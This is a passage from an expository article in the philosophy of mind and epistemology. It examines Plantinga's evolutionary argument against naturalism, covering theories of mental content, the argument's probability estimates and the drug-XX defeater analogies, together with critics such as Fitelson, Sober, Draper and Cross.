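Plantinga uses the difference between simple and abstract beliefs as an objection to naturalistic theories of content. He discusses the American philosopher Fred Dretske's view that some indicators are beliefs. In Dretske's account, a bird may have a state that indicates red spots before it learns anything. If we reward the bird for pecking at red spots, the state begins to cause pecking because it indicates red, and the state becomes a simple belief that there is a red spot. A moth that dodges bats when it hears them also has an indicator, but the moth's genes explain why this state causes dodging, so Dretske does not count it as a belief.

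Plantinga concedes that reliable minds might be quite probable on Dretske's theory, since it is hard to see how a false belief could arise. But he argues that a naturalist cannot accept the theory. A brain state can indicate something only if the state is more likely to occur when that thing is the case than when it isn't. No brain state can indicate that 7 + 5 = 12, because 7 + 5 is always 12. Likewise, if naturalism is true, it is always true, so nothing can indicate it. Dretske's theory therefore implies that nobody could believe naturalism, but a naturalist who reflects on her views knows that she believes it.

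Other naturalists ground content in biological function. They usually understand a thing's function as what natural selection or a similar process selected it for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. In an example from the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive. The slap means danger, because diving does what selection favored it for only if there is danger. Ye (2011), in *Naturalized truth and Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism*, argues that Plantinga can separate usefulness from truth only by presupposing a conception of content that materialists reject. Plantinga's answer to Millikan resembles his answer to Dretske. He argues that people respond to naturalism with despair or relief, or by leaving the church, but that selection favored none of these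 responses for working only when there was no God. He adds that a brain state would have to carry information about naturalism to represent it. According to exapologist (2012), in *Millikan's Reply to Plantinga*, Millikan (2012) replied in *Troubles with Plantinga's Reading of Millikan* that he had severely misread her theory. Plantinga's point about information is open to doubt, since Millikan writes in *Troubles with Wagner's Reading of Millikan* that philosophers usually have good reason to avoid saying that mental states have the function of indicating.

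Plantinga's objection shows that neither indication nor selected responses can directly explain the content of every belief, but they may still explain the content of simple ones. A naturalist can say that people build abstract beliefs out of simpler parts. For example, a person can believe that there are no unicorns by combining the ideas of a horse, a horn and negation, without having an indicator of the absence of unicorns. The belief that there is no God could have a similar structure.

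This reply has a drawback, because someone who can combine ideas freely can form false beliefs as easily as true ones. Even if a theory connects simple beliefs with truth, it doesn't guarantee that beliefs formed by combining ideas are true. The same problem applies to Law's argument and to success semantics, which are most convincing for beliefs that affect what a creature does. A naturalist needs some other reason to expect beliefs with little bearing on action, such as naturalism itself, to be true.

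### Can a naturalist rely on an unfinished theory?

Philosophers have no agreed theory of content. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on the website Philosophy of Brains, describes a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University, who said that people there think the attempt to explain content in naturalistic terms has failed. The post's author thought that Dretske, Millikan and others had made important progress, even if they had not solved every problem. A naturalist who appeals to a naturalistic theory of content therefore relies on something many experts doubt.

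Plantinga allows a naturalist to add a theory about the nature of belief to naturalism and evolution, and he does not exclude reductive materialism merely because it may be implausible. He does rule out some other additions, such as the bare assertion that our faculties are reliable. He objects that the theories of belief either fail to make reliable minds probable or imply that nobody believes naturalism.

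Law's constraint is also much less than a complete theory. People could tell that Ann's trip to the fridge was evidence of what she believed long before anyone tried to define belief. Whether a naturalist may use this knowledge against the probability premise depends on how she acquired it. If it is part of understanding what a belief is, Cross thinks it is already included when we assess how probable reliable faculties are given naturalism and evolution, just as the laws of logic are. If she learned it by observing people whose beliefs she assumed to be mostly true, Plantinga can treat it as extra information and ask whether she is entitled to it. Cross notes that followers of the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who rejected the distinction between conceptual truths and other truths, could not give either answer.

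Cross also suggests that a naturalist may be more certain that true beliefs are useful than she is of any claim about how content arises. He compares her to someone who thinks that a purely physical being would not be conscious. If an infallible oracle told this person that she was purely physical, she would conclude that she had been wrong about physical beings, not that she had never felt pain. Similarly, a naturalist who finds that her view of content makes reliable minds improbable could take this as a reason to revise that view. Plantinga would object that she is using the beliefs in question. But his own assumption of equal probabilities is also an unproven claim about content, and it is much less obvious than the claim that a thirsty man does better if he knows where the water is.

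A naturalist who is unsure which theory of content is correct can still divide her confidence between them. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.6 to the view that behavior constrains content, and a probability of 0.9 to her faculties being reliable if that view is true. Even if she gives reliability a probability of zero on Plantinga's view of content, its overall probability is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If she is 90 percent confident that behavior constrains content, the overall probability rises to 0.81. An unfinished theory can therefore raise the probability of reliability a good deal, but only if she is willing to estimate how likely the theory is to be right. If she has no idea, she has to call the probability of reliability inscrutable, and Plantinga maintains that this is enough for his argument.

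## Are the argument's probabilities well founded?

Plantinga's main argument and the preliminary argument he later dropped both depend on the claim that reliable minds are improbable given naturalism and evolution.

### The preliminary argument

The preliminary argument counted the reliability of our faculties (R) as evidence against naturalism and evolution (N&E). Plantinga used Bayes's theorem:

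P(N&E | R) = P(R | N&E) × P(N&E) ÷ P(R)

P(N&E) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, its probability before we consider R. Plantinga set P(R) close to 1 because we all believe R, and he took P(R | N&E) to be low. The result is then low whatever the prior is, since a prior cannot exceed 1.

Fitelson and Sober showed that his assumptions contradict one another. Plantinga also said that N&E and traditional theism had comparable prior probabilities and were the only significant alternatives, so each should have a prior of about 0.5. Suppose the probability of R is 0.2 given N&E and 0.9 given theism. Then:

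P(R) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

P(R), the probability that our cognitive faculties are reliable, comes to 0.55, which is far below 1. If we put 1 into Bayes's theorem instead, the probability given R is 0.1 for naturalism and evolution (N&E) and 0.45 for theism, although the two should add up to 1. Plantinga could raise P(R) by adding a third theory that makes R almost certain, but that theory would need a far higher prior than theism, and the argument would then support it instead. He could also drop the equal priors, but P(R) would be close to 1 only if theism were almost certain from the start.

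In *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) admitted an error that came from using the value close to 1. We have plenty of evidence that our faculties work, so R is nearly certain given all we know. But to find out which hypothesis R supports, we have to ask how probable R is without that evidence. Fitelson and Sober compare this to seeing a wet sidewalk. The observer is certain that the sidewalk is wet, but its wetness is evidence of rain only because sidewalks are usually dry.

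Nunley (2005) writes in *A Defense of Alvin Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* that the repaired version is in the 2000 edition of *Warrant and Proper Function*. As he describes it, the preliminary argument is that our rational faculties are more likely given theism than given naturalism, so they count as evidence for theism. This reasoning is valid, but how confident of theism it should leave us depends on how confident we were before. With the figures above, R makes the odds on theism 4.5 times as high. A person who began 50 percent confident of theism should become about 82 percent confident, but a person who began 90 percent confident of N&E should still be 67 percent confident of it.

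Someone who accepts both naturalism and evolution may also have other evidence for them. Fitelson and Sober point out that when someone draws the seven of diamonds, which had one chance in 52, we don't conclude that the pack was rigged. They add that the same reasoning would let a theist replace any probabilistic theory. Quantum mechanics makes many experimental results only probable, and the hypothesis that God willed a result makes it certain, but physicists don't prefer that hypothesis.

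### Changing the figures

In the main argument, P(R | N&E) is itself the result that matters. Plantinga's first calculation gave a probability of 0.3 that the content of beliefs affects behavior, and the result was 0.41. If we raise the 0.3 to 0.9 and leave everything else alone, we get:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

The result also depends on how likely reliable faculties are if content does affect behavior. Plantinga allowed 0.9 in that calculation, but in 1993 he had said only "somewhat greater than 1/2". The table shows the total for 0.9 and for 0.5, using his 0.2 in both for the case where content has no effect.

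| Probability that content affects behavior | Total, if R then has a probability of 0.9 | Total, if R then has a probability of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.47 |

Nunley defends figures that give a total of 0.35 or less. He argues that naturalists have no promising account of how content could cause behavior, so they should give this a probability of at most 0.5. He also thinks R should get no more than 0.5 even if content causes useful behavior, because we can imagine far more false beliefs than true ones that would lead to any given useful action. The first argument is weak. A naturalist may be confident that her beliefs affect what she does without being able to explain how, just as people knew that willow bark eased pain long before anyone could explain why.

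In *Interpreting the Probabilities in Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, Neels (2021) points out that most people are confident that beliefs affect behavior. He sees no reason why accepting naturalism and evolution (N&E) should make anyone less confident. Philosophers who think that everything is physical often accuse dualists of leaving the mind with no effect on the body. Neels says that even with Plantinga's 1993 estimate, someone with the commonsense view of belief gets a probability slightly above one half that our minds are reliable given N&E, which hardly counts as low.

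Plantinga says he means objective probabilities, not anyone's degree of confidence. But nobody has observed a sample of planets on which unguided evolution produced creatures with beliefs, so his figures cannot come from counting cases. They are based on opinions in the philosophy of mind, and a naturalist with different opinions has no reason to accept them.

### One half for each belief

Plantinga's second calculation avoids some of these choices by giving every belief a probability of one half. He appeals to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should consider alternatives equally likely if we have no reason to favor one over another.

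The principle of indifference gives different answers depending on which alternatives we treat as equally likely. Plantinga treats every pattern of truth and falsehood among a creature's 1,000 beliefs as equally likely, and so gets a probability below 10⁻⁵⁸ that at least 750 are true. We could instead treat every number of true beliefs, from 0 to 1,000, as equally likely. Each belief would still have a probability of one half of being true, but 251 of the 1,001 possible numbers are at least 750, so the probability of reliable faculties would be about 25 percent. Both calculations assume the same lack of information about the beliefs, and the principle gives us no way to choose between them.

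Marques Segundo objects that the method would let us discredit almost any source of information without examining it. He imagines a historian who finds reports that an obscure mathematician proved ten theorems. Knowing nothing about his ability, the historian gives each proof a probability of one half of being correct. The probability that all ten are correct is then 1 in 1,024, so the historian concludes that the mathematician was unreliable. Plantinga requires only three quarters of the beliefs to be true, which here means at least eight correct proofs, and the probability of that is about 5.5 percent. But it would be just as absurd to dismiss the mathematician on those grounds without reading the proofs.

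Marques Segundo also accuses Plantinga of assuming what he has to prove. Suppose half of the unfamiliar animals a creature meets are predators. If it forms the belief "here is a predator" about 95 percent of the predators and 5 percent of the harmless animals, then 95 percent of these beliefs are true. For only half of them to be true, it would have to form the belief as often about harmless animals as about predators. Assigning a probability of one half therefore seems to presuppose a mechanism that doesn't distinguish predators from harmless animals and so is already unreliable.

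Plantinga could answer that he is only expressing ignorance. For all he knows, the mechanism may get 95 percent of its beliefs right or 95 percent wrong, and if these are equally likely, each belief has a probability of one half. This answers the charge but invalidates his calculation, which requires the beliefs to be independent. If one belief turns out to be true, the mechanism is probably the one that gets 95 percent right, and the probability that the next belief is true rises to 0.905. On these assumptions, the probability that the mechanism is reliable is about one half, not 10⁻⁵⁸.

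Besides appealing to ignorance, Plantinga supports the figure by arguing that once a belief causes useful behavior, its truth makes no further difference to selection. Fitelson and Sober accept this but argue that true beliefs can still be more likely to evolve than false ones. If we already know that a storm is coming, a low barometer reading makes rain no more probable than a high one does, but it doesn't follow that barometer readings are no evidence of rain. Similarly, suppose that 100 creatures have a true belief about where water is and 100 have a false one, and that 90 of the first group and 10 of the second reach water. Selection preserves the 100 that reach water, whatever they believe, and 90 of them have the true belief.

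Plantinga replies, as Nunley reports, that faculties producing mostly false beliefs were "not much" less likely to be among the candidates for selection than faculties producing mostly true ones, because whenever a creature could have a true belief, it could also have a false one. He doesn't claim that selection chose among all conceivable minds. But his reason concerns single beliefs, and it doesn't show that the two kinds of faculty were about equally likely to be available. For every correct thermometer reading there is a possible wrong one, yet thermometers that are always wrong are harder to come by than ordinary ones.

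### What independence does

A creature forms many beliefs with the same eyes, the same memory and the same habits of reasoning, so its errors are likely to come in groups. Suppose that its 1,000 beliefs come from ten faculties, with 100 beliefs from each, and that each faculty is either wholly right or wholly wrong, with a probability of one half. Every belief still has a probability of one half. But at least three quarters of the beliefs are now true whenever at least eight faculties are right. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong faculties. Eight are right in 45 of them, nine in 10, and all ten in one, so the probability is:

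(45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 5.5 percent

This probability is far higher than 10⁻⁵⁸. Beliefs from the same faculty tend to be right or wrong together, though real faculties are neither wholly right nor wholly wrong.

A probability of 5.5 percent is still low enough for Plantinga's argument. To get a high probability, the naturalist also has to reject the figure of one half. If each of the ten faculties has a 90 percent chance of being right, there is about a 93 percent chance that at least eight are right. The naturalist therefore needs a positive reason to expect faculties to be right, such as a connection between what a belief is about and what it makes a creature do.

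### When nobody can estimate the probability

In the outline of a lecture at Biola University, Plantinga himself calls the argument for a low estimate "pretty weak" because the figures behind it are shaky. He suggests that it may be better to call the probability inscrutable. Suppose a naturalist accepts Plantinga's 0.9 and 0.2 for the two cases but has no idea how likely content is to affect behavior. The total could then be anything from 0.2 to 0.9, so she has no grounds for calling it low, high or one half.

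Paul Draper thinks this is the naturalist's actual position. *In Defense of Sensible Naturalism* (Draper 2007) distinguishes two kinds of naturalism. "Sensible" naturalism holds that beliefs affect behavior through their content, and that having a content is not the same as having a physical property that an outside observer could describe. "Extreme" naturalism covers the views that beliefs don't exist, that they or their contents have no effects, or that having a content is the same as having such a physical property.

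Draper argues that reliable faculties are very likely if sensible naturalism is true. He imagines finding an alligator in his bathtub. He might survive if he believed that it was a beautiful mermaid and that mermaids are dangerous. But most false beliefs, such as that the tub is empty or that the animal is a rubber duck, would get him killed. He is therefore much more likely to survive if his beliefs about the tub are mostly true. He grants, for the sake of argument, that reliable faculties are unlikely if extreme naturalism is true. But nobody could have predicted from N&E alone which kind of naturalism is true, so the overall probability of reliable faculties is inscrutable.

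Draper therefore accepts the probability premise in its "low or inscrutable" form but denies that it should trouble a naturalist. He compares her with a theist who accepts evolution. This theist thinks reliable minds are likely because God used evolution to produce them. If she sets aside her belief in God and considers evolution alone, the probability of R becomes:

P(R | E) = P(R | N&E) × P(N | E) + P(R | not-N & E) × P(not-N | E)

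She can't estimate P(R | E), since she can't estimate P(R | N&E) or how likely naturalism is given only evolution. But nobody thinks she should therefore stop trusting her mind, because she believes more about her origins than E. Likewise, a sensible naturalist believes more than N&E. Draper says the probability of R will always become inscrutable if we leave out enough of what someone believes about the origin of her mind.

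Fitelson and Sober make a similar point about special relativity. Physicists don't know how probable the theory is given that birds fly, but this is no reason to doubt it. Plantinga can dismiss this example because his 2000 extract considers only facts about how our faculties arose and what they are for. He can't dismiss Draper's comparison so easily, because evolution is such a fact. He would have to show that the theist is entitled to her additional belief and that the naturalist is not entitled to hers.

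### How much biology to include

The probability of R also depends on how much we include in E. Taken strictly, Plantinga's definition covers only the processes of evolution, not which animals evolved or how they lived. Natural selection and random mutation alone don't make it probable that any planet will have eyes or primates, so we shouldn't expect to learn much from them about whether minds are reliable.

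Marques Segundo explains that biologists often base predictions on an optimality model, which compares the traits that actually occurred in a population and calculates which did most for survival and reproduction under the given conditions. For belief-forming mechanisms, the model could compare one that is right more than 90 percent of the time with others that are right half the time or less. It would also need to include the energy each mechanism uses, the harm done by each kind of mistake, and the dangers of the environment. The best mechanism need not be the most accurate, just as a soccer team with an excellent defense may do well enough with a mediocre goalkeeper.

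Plantinga supplies no such model. In his account, the first creatures with beliefs all have the same chance of being right, so selection has no differences in accuracy to act on. Marques Segundo is right that this leaves the low estimate without biological support, but he admits that naturalists who merely assert that accurate minds were the fittest have no biological support either. He thinks that if a good model did predict unreliable minds, biologists would treat this as a puzzle. For example, Thomson's gazelles leap conspicuously in front of predators, which seems likely to get them killed, so biologists looked for a hidden advantage.

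A naturalist can't, however, include in E the fact that people's memories usually turn out to be right, because she would be assuming part of R. Draper suggests that we set aside all specific evidence for R but keep our general knowledge. She may then include the fact that our ancestors lived in varied and changing surroundings, which doesn't imply that any of their beliefs were true. Such facts can raise the probability of R a good deal, since errors that are harmless in one environment may be disastrous in the next. Plantinga would ask how she knows these facts if her faculties are in doubt, but that question concerns the defeat premise and doesn't affect how probable R is given those facts.

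### Does theism do better?

Plantinga thinks theists can expect human minds to be reliable because they believe God made humans in his image. According to the lecture outline, this includes giving them what they need for knowledge.

The belief goes well beyond the claim that some creator exists, since a creator might not care what we believe, or might enjoy deceiving us. Adding that God started evolution is not enough either. Fitelson and Sober argue that if God then acted only through the processes biologists describe, R is exactly as probable as it would be without him. This seems too strong, since God might have chosen the starting conditions with us in mind. But the theist does need to assume that God in some way intended us to have knowledge.

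Even with that addition, it is unclear how well theism fits what we know about our minds. Psychologists have found that people make systematic errors in reasoning. Fitelson and Sober therefore suggest replacing R with a longer description of how reliable we are on each subject. Evolution may predict this uneven reliability better than the hypothesis of a perfect designer does. However, the longer description will have a low probability on almost any theory, so we can learn something from that probability only by comparing theories. For example, if a theory gives each of 500 independent facts a probability of 0.99, the probability of all of them together is less than 1 percent.

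A theist can say that God had reasons to give us limited minds, perhaps to help us develop morally. Marques Segundo objects that this reply protects the theory without making it testable. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and astronomers looked and found Neptune. Marques Segundo sees no comparable prediction that would let us test whether God guided the evolution of the mind.

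In *Biblical and Theistic Arguments Against the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, Nieminen, Boudry and colleagues (2017) argue that Christian theism itself gives grounds for doubt. Plantinga accepts the Bible as a source of knowledge, yet God deceives people in several of its passages. In 1 Kings he sends a lying spirit to King Ahab's prophets, and in 2 Thessalonians he sends unbelievers a "strong delusion". A Christian might answer that God deceives only the wicked, but Nieminen and colleagues ask how anyone could be sure of not being wicked. They add that miracles would make nature unpredictable, so we could no longer rely on scientific laws.

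These passages don't support so large a conclusion. Ahab's prophets were wrong about one battle, but they could still have been right about nearly everything else. Someone who saw the sea part would have an accurate belief about a very unusual event. Nieminen and colleagues risk repeating a mistake that critics find in Plantinga, moving from the possibility of widespread error to serious doubt about reliability.

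Their better argument responds to the many theists who say that God may allow suffering for good reasons that we can't understand. Nieminen and colleagues reply that he might then also have good reasons for deceiving us, perhaps for our own benefit. A theist who claims to know so little about God's purposes can hardly be confident that he wanted us to have mostly true beliefs, so for her the probability of R given theism would be inscrutable too. She can avoid this by relying on the more specific belief that God intended us to have knowledge, but then she is doing what Draper's sensible naturalist does.

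### A God who could not have failed to exist

Plantinga also believes that God exists necessarily, which means that God exists in every possible world, or every way things could have been. This causes a problem with the definition of conditional probability:

P(R | N&E) = P(R & N & E) ÷ P(N & E)

If God exists in every possible world, naturalism is true in none. If objective probability measures the proportion of possible worlds in which something is true, P(N&E) is then zero, and P(R | N&E) is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by P(N&E). Neels proves that anyone who gives P(R | N&E) a value, even a low one, must give naturalism a probability above zero, so there must be a possible world without God. But Plantinga holds that God exists in all possible worlds or in none, so God would exist in none. Wunder (2015), in *The modality of theism and probabilistic natural theology*,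 concludes that the evolutionary argument and this view of God together appear to imply that theism is necessarily false. He had corresponded with Plantinga about the problem and thinks Plantinga's replies leave most of it unresolved.

The problem arises from Plantinga's combination of views, so it does little to help a naturalist. An atheist such as Nagel could say that R is improbable given N&E without contradicting himself. Plantinga could also use epistemic probability, which measures how confident a rational person should be. For example, a mathematician can reasonably assign a probability of one half to the claim that some huge number is prime, even though the claim is either necessarily true or necessarily false.

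Neels argues that if rational people may start from different degrees of confidence, many naturalists will start out nearly certain that content affects behavior, and the premise will be false for them. Plantinga could rule this out with the principle of indifference, but the principle would also count against his own view that people can rationally believe in God without any argument. Neels says it would let such a person assign God's existence a probability of at most one half. Plantinga might answer that a person can have grounds for a belief, such as an experience, without having an argument for it. But a naturalist can say the same about her belief that she went to the fridge because she thought there was beer in it.

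Neels suggests that Plantinga might do better to drop probabilities and say that if naturalism and evolution were true, our faculties would be unreliable. This avoids dividing by zero, but it is a stronger claim than Plantinga's original one. A person can think a coin is unlikely to land heads ten times in a row without claiming to know that it won't. Plantinga's calculations would support at most the claim that our faculties are unlikely to be reliable if naturalism and evolution are true.

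## If reliability is improbable, is every belief undermined?

Suppose a naturalist accepts the probability premise, that reliable faculties (R) are improbable given naturalism and evolution (N&E), but still believes in all three. According to the defeat premise, she can't rationally do this, and Plantinga adds that if she has to give up R, she has to give up all her other beliefs too. He supports the defeat premise with analogies and has never derived it from a general rule about when a low probability defeats a belief. Nunley, who defends the argument, agrees with the philosopher Erik Wielenberg that the whole of it is an argument from analogy.

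### The drug, the radio and the thermometer

Plantinga's main analogy involves a drug he calls XX. Within two hours, it destroys the reliability of memory, perception and reasoning in 95 percent of the people who take it. A gene protects the other 5 percent. A man believes he took XX a couple of hours ago, and he has no idea whether he has the gene. Plantinga says the man now has a defeater for his belief that his mind is reliable.

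Cross quotes a continuation in which the man seems to get a call from his doctor saying he has the gene. Plantinga thinks this makes no difference. He asks us to imagine a stranger, Sam, who has taken XX and believes he has had such a call. We wouldn't conclude that Sam's mind is sound, because the drug may well have produced this belief. Plantinga thinks the man should judge himself as he would judge Sam.

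Two other analogies involve instruments. In the extract from 2000, Plantinga imagines a space traveler who lands on an unknown planet and finds something that looks like a radio. It plays English sentences about things she knows nothing about, such as the weather in Beijing and whether Caesar had eggs on toast the morning he crossed the Rubicon. She believes what she hears at first, but then realizes that she has no idea where the device came from or what it is for. Plantinga thinks she should then stop believing it. In another example, a man learns that his thermometer came from a factory run by a saboteur who makes some of its instruments unreliable. The man can't say how likely his own thermometer is to work, so he should stop relying on it.

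The thermometer and radio examples suit the version of the argument in which the probability of R is inscrutable rather than low. Both are persuasive, but the man can test his thermometer in boiling water and the traveler can wait until the radio mentions something she can check, whereas someone who doubts her whole mind has nothing else to check it with.

### Why no test could restore trust

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid remarked that if we doubted a man's honesty, it would be ridiculous to ask him whether he was honest. Plantinga thinks the naturalist is in a similar position. If she had her mind tested in a laboratory and passed every test, she would still have to read, understand and remember the report, and then infer that people who pass such tests are reliable. At every step she would use the faculties she was trying to check. The American philosopher William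 Alston called this epistemic circularity, relying on a faculty to show that the same faculty is reliable. Plantinga says this circularity is why the naturalist's defeater "can't be defeated".

Epistemic circularity is a problem for theists as well as naturalists. Fitelson and Sober point out that a theist who trusts her reason because she believes God designed it has used her reason to reach that belief. Neither she nor the naturalist could refute someone who doubted everything at once. Reid concluded that we should trust our faculties without proof. He thought it arbitrary to trust reason but not perception, since they "came both out of the same shop".

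Plantinga largely agrees with Reid. We normally take people at their word, and a man's word becomes useless as evidence of his honesty only when we have reason to suspect him. Likewise, epistemic circularity is a problem for the naturalist only if the low probability of R is a good reason to suspect her mind. Plantinga therefore can't use the circularity to show that the low probability is a good reason.

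Plantinga lets the naturalist cite other beliefs that might stop the defeater from arising, but his 2011 book excludes R itself and anything she believes only on the evidence of R. Cross finds this condition ambiguous. If it excludes every belief that presupposes a reliable mind, it excludes all beliefs, including Plantinga's. If it excludes only beliefs she inferred using R as an explicit premise, she may cite "my memory is generally reliable" or "my predictions have turned out to be accurate". But the man who took XX could say the same things, and they don't seem to help him. Cross concludes that the defeat premise depends entirely on the analogies.

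### What else the naturalist knows

The four aces example showed that a low conditional probability does not by itself defeat a belief. Plantinga accepts this, but Merricks (2002) replies in *Conditional Probability and Defeat* that Plantinga then has to explain why a low probability would defeat belief in R.

Merricks imagines that he has used a telephone for years without trouble and then learns that nearly all phones from the same company are unreliable. He thinks he should conclude that he was lucky with his. Suppose that only 5 percent of the company's phones are reliable, that a reliable phone connects 99 percent of calls and an unreliable one 50 percent, and that his phone has connected all of its last ten calls. A reliable phone would do this with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, and an unreliable one with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The probability that his phone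 is reliable is therefore:

(0.05 × 0.904) ÷ (0.05 × 0.904 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.98

The probability is 5 percent given only the manufacturer, but about 98 percent given everything he knows. The principle of total evidence requires us to use everything we know. Fitelson and Sober object that Plantinga ignored this principle in 1993, when he wrote that the naturalist "has no other information about R". They say he never defended this assumption. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor adds in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism?* (1994) that it is reasonable to suppose our faculties are basically reliable, even if all the evidence for this is circular.

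The same objection applies to Plantinga's comparison between us and creatures on another planet. Merricks says we should have no opinion about the creatures' minds because we know nothing about them except how they evolved. If we had lived among them and found them sensible, we might still think so after learning how they evolved. Similarly, he says that if he discovered that a demon had made his brother by a method that rarely produces reliable minds, he would conclude that his brother was one of the exceptions.

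However, the man who took XX also had good reason to trust his mind before he took it. If that were enough, he could conclude that he was among the 5 percent whose minds the drug leaves reliable, and hardly anyone would accept that inference. A reply to Plantinga should not defend the naturalist's trust in his own mind with reasoning that would equally justify this man's.

The two cases differ partly in timing. The drug acted after the man had built up a good record, so his record is little evidence that his mind is reliable now. The naturalist's faculties evolved before she formed any beliefs, and her record comes from the faculties she still has.

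But timing can't be the whole answer. Suppose a woman learns that a nurse gave her XX at birth. Her record also comes from the mind she still has, but it consists of memories and perceptions that a damaged mind might have invented. Merricks, by contrast, could check his phone with his own hearing, which is independent of the phone company. The principle of total evidence shows that a low probability is not enough for defeat, but to use it, naturalists need evidence that they would be unlikely to have if their minds were unreliable.

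Fitelson and Sober find another possible defense in a principle Plantinga proposed in 1994. Roughly, one belief cannot defeat another if the believer rationally thinks she is entitled to the first because she is entitled to the second. Many naturalists think they are entitled to believe in evolution only because their faculties are reliable, so by this principle N&E couldn't defeat R. But the man who took XX is entitled to believe that he took it only if his memory is reliable, so the principle would protect him too. That seems to be a better reason to doubt the principle than to trust his mind.

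Cross argues that some circular evidence must be acceptable. Given only the general principles of evolution, it is extremely improbable that any particular person would exist. Nobody should doubt her own existence for this reason, even though any evidence she could cite, such as the fact that she is thinking, presupposes that she exists. The same holds for a theist who believes that God chose her from endless possible creatures. This reply rightly allows the man who took XX to keep believing that he exists, since he can be sure of that however confused he is. But he can't be equally sure about tigers or evolution.

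### Trust that needs no argument

The Christian philosopher Michael Bergmann defended the naturalist in "Commonsense Naturalism" (2002). According to exapologist, he argues that beliefs from sources such as perception and memory are highly warranted without any argument, so a probabilistic argument against the reliability of these sources doesn't defeat those beliefs or the naturalist's trust in her faculties.

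Plantinga had used a similar idea to defend religious belief. He imagines that an embarrassing letter has been stolen. He had a motive and an opportunity, and a reliable witness says she saw him at the scene, but he remembers spending the afternoon alone in the woods. He should believe his memory, although everyone else has good reason to think him guilty. exapologist objects that Plantinga is inconsistent. When critics argue that God's existence is improbable given the suffering in the world, Plantinga answers that a probabilistic argument can't undermine a basic belief if the believer holds it firmly enough. But he thinks such an argument can undermine the naturalist's trust in her mind.

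Plantinga can answer that the evidence about the letter suggests that the accused man is guilty but gives him no reason to think his memory is bad. If the man learned that he had taken a drug that causes false memories of walks in the woods, he could no longer rely on the memory in the same way. XX is like this drug because it affects the source of a person's beliefs, and Plantinga thinks the naturalist's view of her origins has the same effect. The man who took XX also trusts his mind without argument, as firmly as anyone else, so Bergmann's reply, as exapologist summarizes it, would excuse him as well. Bergmann would need to explain why we can keep our basic trust after learning about evolution but not after discovering that we had taken XX.

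In *It's No Illusion!*, Plantinga concedes that a person who took XX would go on assuming that her mind was reliable even if it was working properly, because giving up the assumption could throw all her thinking into chaos. He claims only that she would give it up if the truth-seeking parts of her mind worked alone. He calls this a purely alethic defeater, from the Greek word for truth. The charge that the naturalist is irrational is therefore milder than it sounds, since her thinking isn't unhealthy and she could hardly do anything else.

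### Is coherence evidence of a reliable mind?

The philosopher William Talbott accepts the probability premise for the sake of argument but thinks the defeater is an illusion. He describes twenty scientists who take XX, knowing that only one of them has the protective gene. One of them, Helen, then seems to see the others behaving as if there were pink elephants in the room and they had forgotten all their chemistry. She sees no elephants and seems to remember her chemistry. Talbott thinks she can conclude that she has the gene, because her experiences and memories fit together.

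Plantinga answers that Helen can't assume her experiences fit together. To know that they do, she has to remember them, and the drug may have damaged her memory. She also relies on memory for what she believes about the effects of XX. In dreams, our experience usually seems to make sense, and sometimes we realize that it didn't only after we wake. The most Helen can know is that her experiences and memories seem to her to fit together. Plantinga says that if we learned this about a stranger who had taken XX, we would still put the probability that she was reliable at about 5 percent.

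The answer depends on how often an unreliable mind would seem coherent to its owner. Plantinga says that this probability is either inscrutable or not far from one half. Suppose it is exactly one half, and suppose a reliable mind always seems coherent. Then the probability that Helen is reliable, given that her mind seems coherent to her, is:

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.095

This is almost double the original 5 percent but still low. If only one unreliable mind in a thousand seemed coherent, the result would be very different:

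0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.98

Helen's probability rises above one half if fewer than one unreliable mind in 19 seems coherent. Plantinga defends his own estimate by observing that seriously deluded people often have coherent beliefs. But such people are poor evidence about minds that are wrong about nearly everything. A man who thinks spies are following him usually knows where his front door is and what he had for lunch.

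Talbott's last example involves a substance called ZZ, which also makes people unreliable. A man learns that he was exposed to it as a child but received a cure, along with all the other children in the world. Plantinga agrees that this man has no defeater, since he learns of the danger and the cure at the same time, but denies that this helps the naturalist, who hasn't heard of any cure. She might answer that a close connection between the content of beliefs and behavior protects her, but she would then be disputing the probability premise.

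### Cross's dilemma

Plantinga doesn't say what it is like to be unreliable after taking XX. Cross argues that the analogy fails whichever way we complete it.

Suppose XX puts 95 percent of its takers into a coma in which they believe only that they are itchy. A man who took it two hours ago and doesn't feel itchy can be confident that he escaped the coma. Cross gives a similar example of a pill that makes 99 percent of people severely paranoid. Paranoid people often deny that they are paranoid because they think their fears are justified. But a man who took the pill, feels calm and suspects nobody can reasonably conclude that he is in the other 1 percent. Cross says he wouldn't worry much if he learned he had taken XX. Many drugs cause delusions, but one that could imitate his ordinary experience in detail would be so remarkable that he would have read about it in the news.

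Suppose instead that XX gives the 95 percent experiences just like a healthy person's. Cross agrees with Plantinga that a man who took this drug could not reasonably go on trusting his mind. But it is no longer clear that the naturalist is in the same position, because the probability premise is that evolved creatures are unlikely to have reliable minds, and this doesn't specify how the world would seem to creatures with unreliable minds.

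Cross thinks things would probably seem very different to someone whose brain states had arbitrary contents, because what we believe usually matches how things seem to us. A person might know that a stick in water is straight although it looks bent, but such conflicts are exceptions, and they feel different from ordinary belief. It is hard to imagine someone who believed she was climbing a mountain while everything seemed to her exactly as it does to a writer at a desk. The naturalist can therefore say that she would probably notice something strange if her own brain states had arbitrary contents.

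This reply handles the case of the drug XX better than the earlier ones. On this view, the man can still trust his mind if the drug's usual effects are obvious and he has none of them, but not if a damaged mind would feel just like a healthy one.

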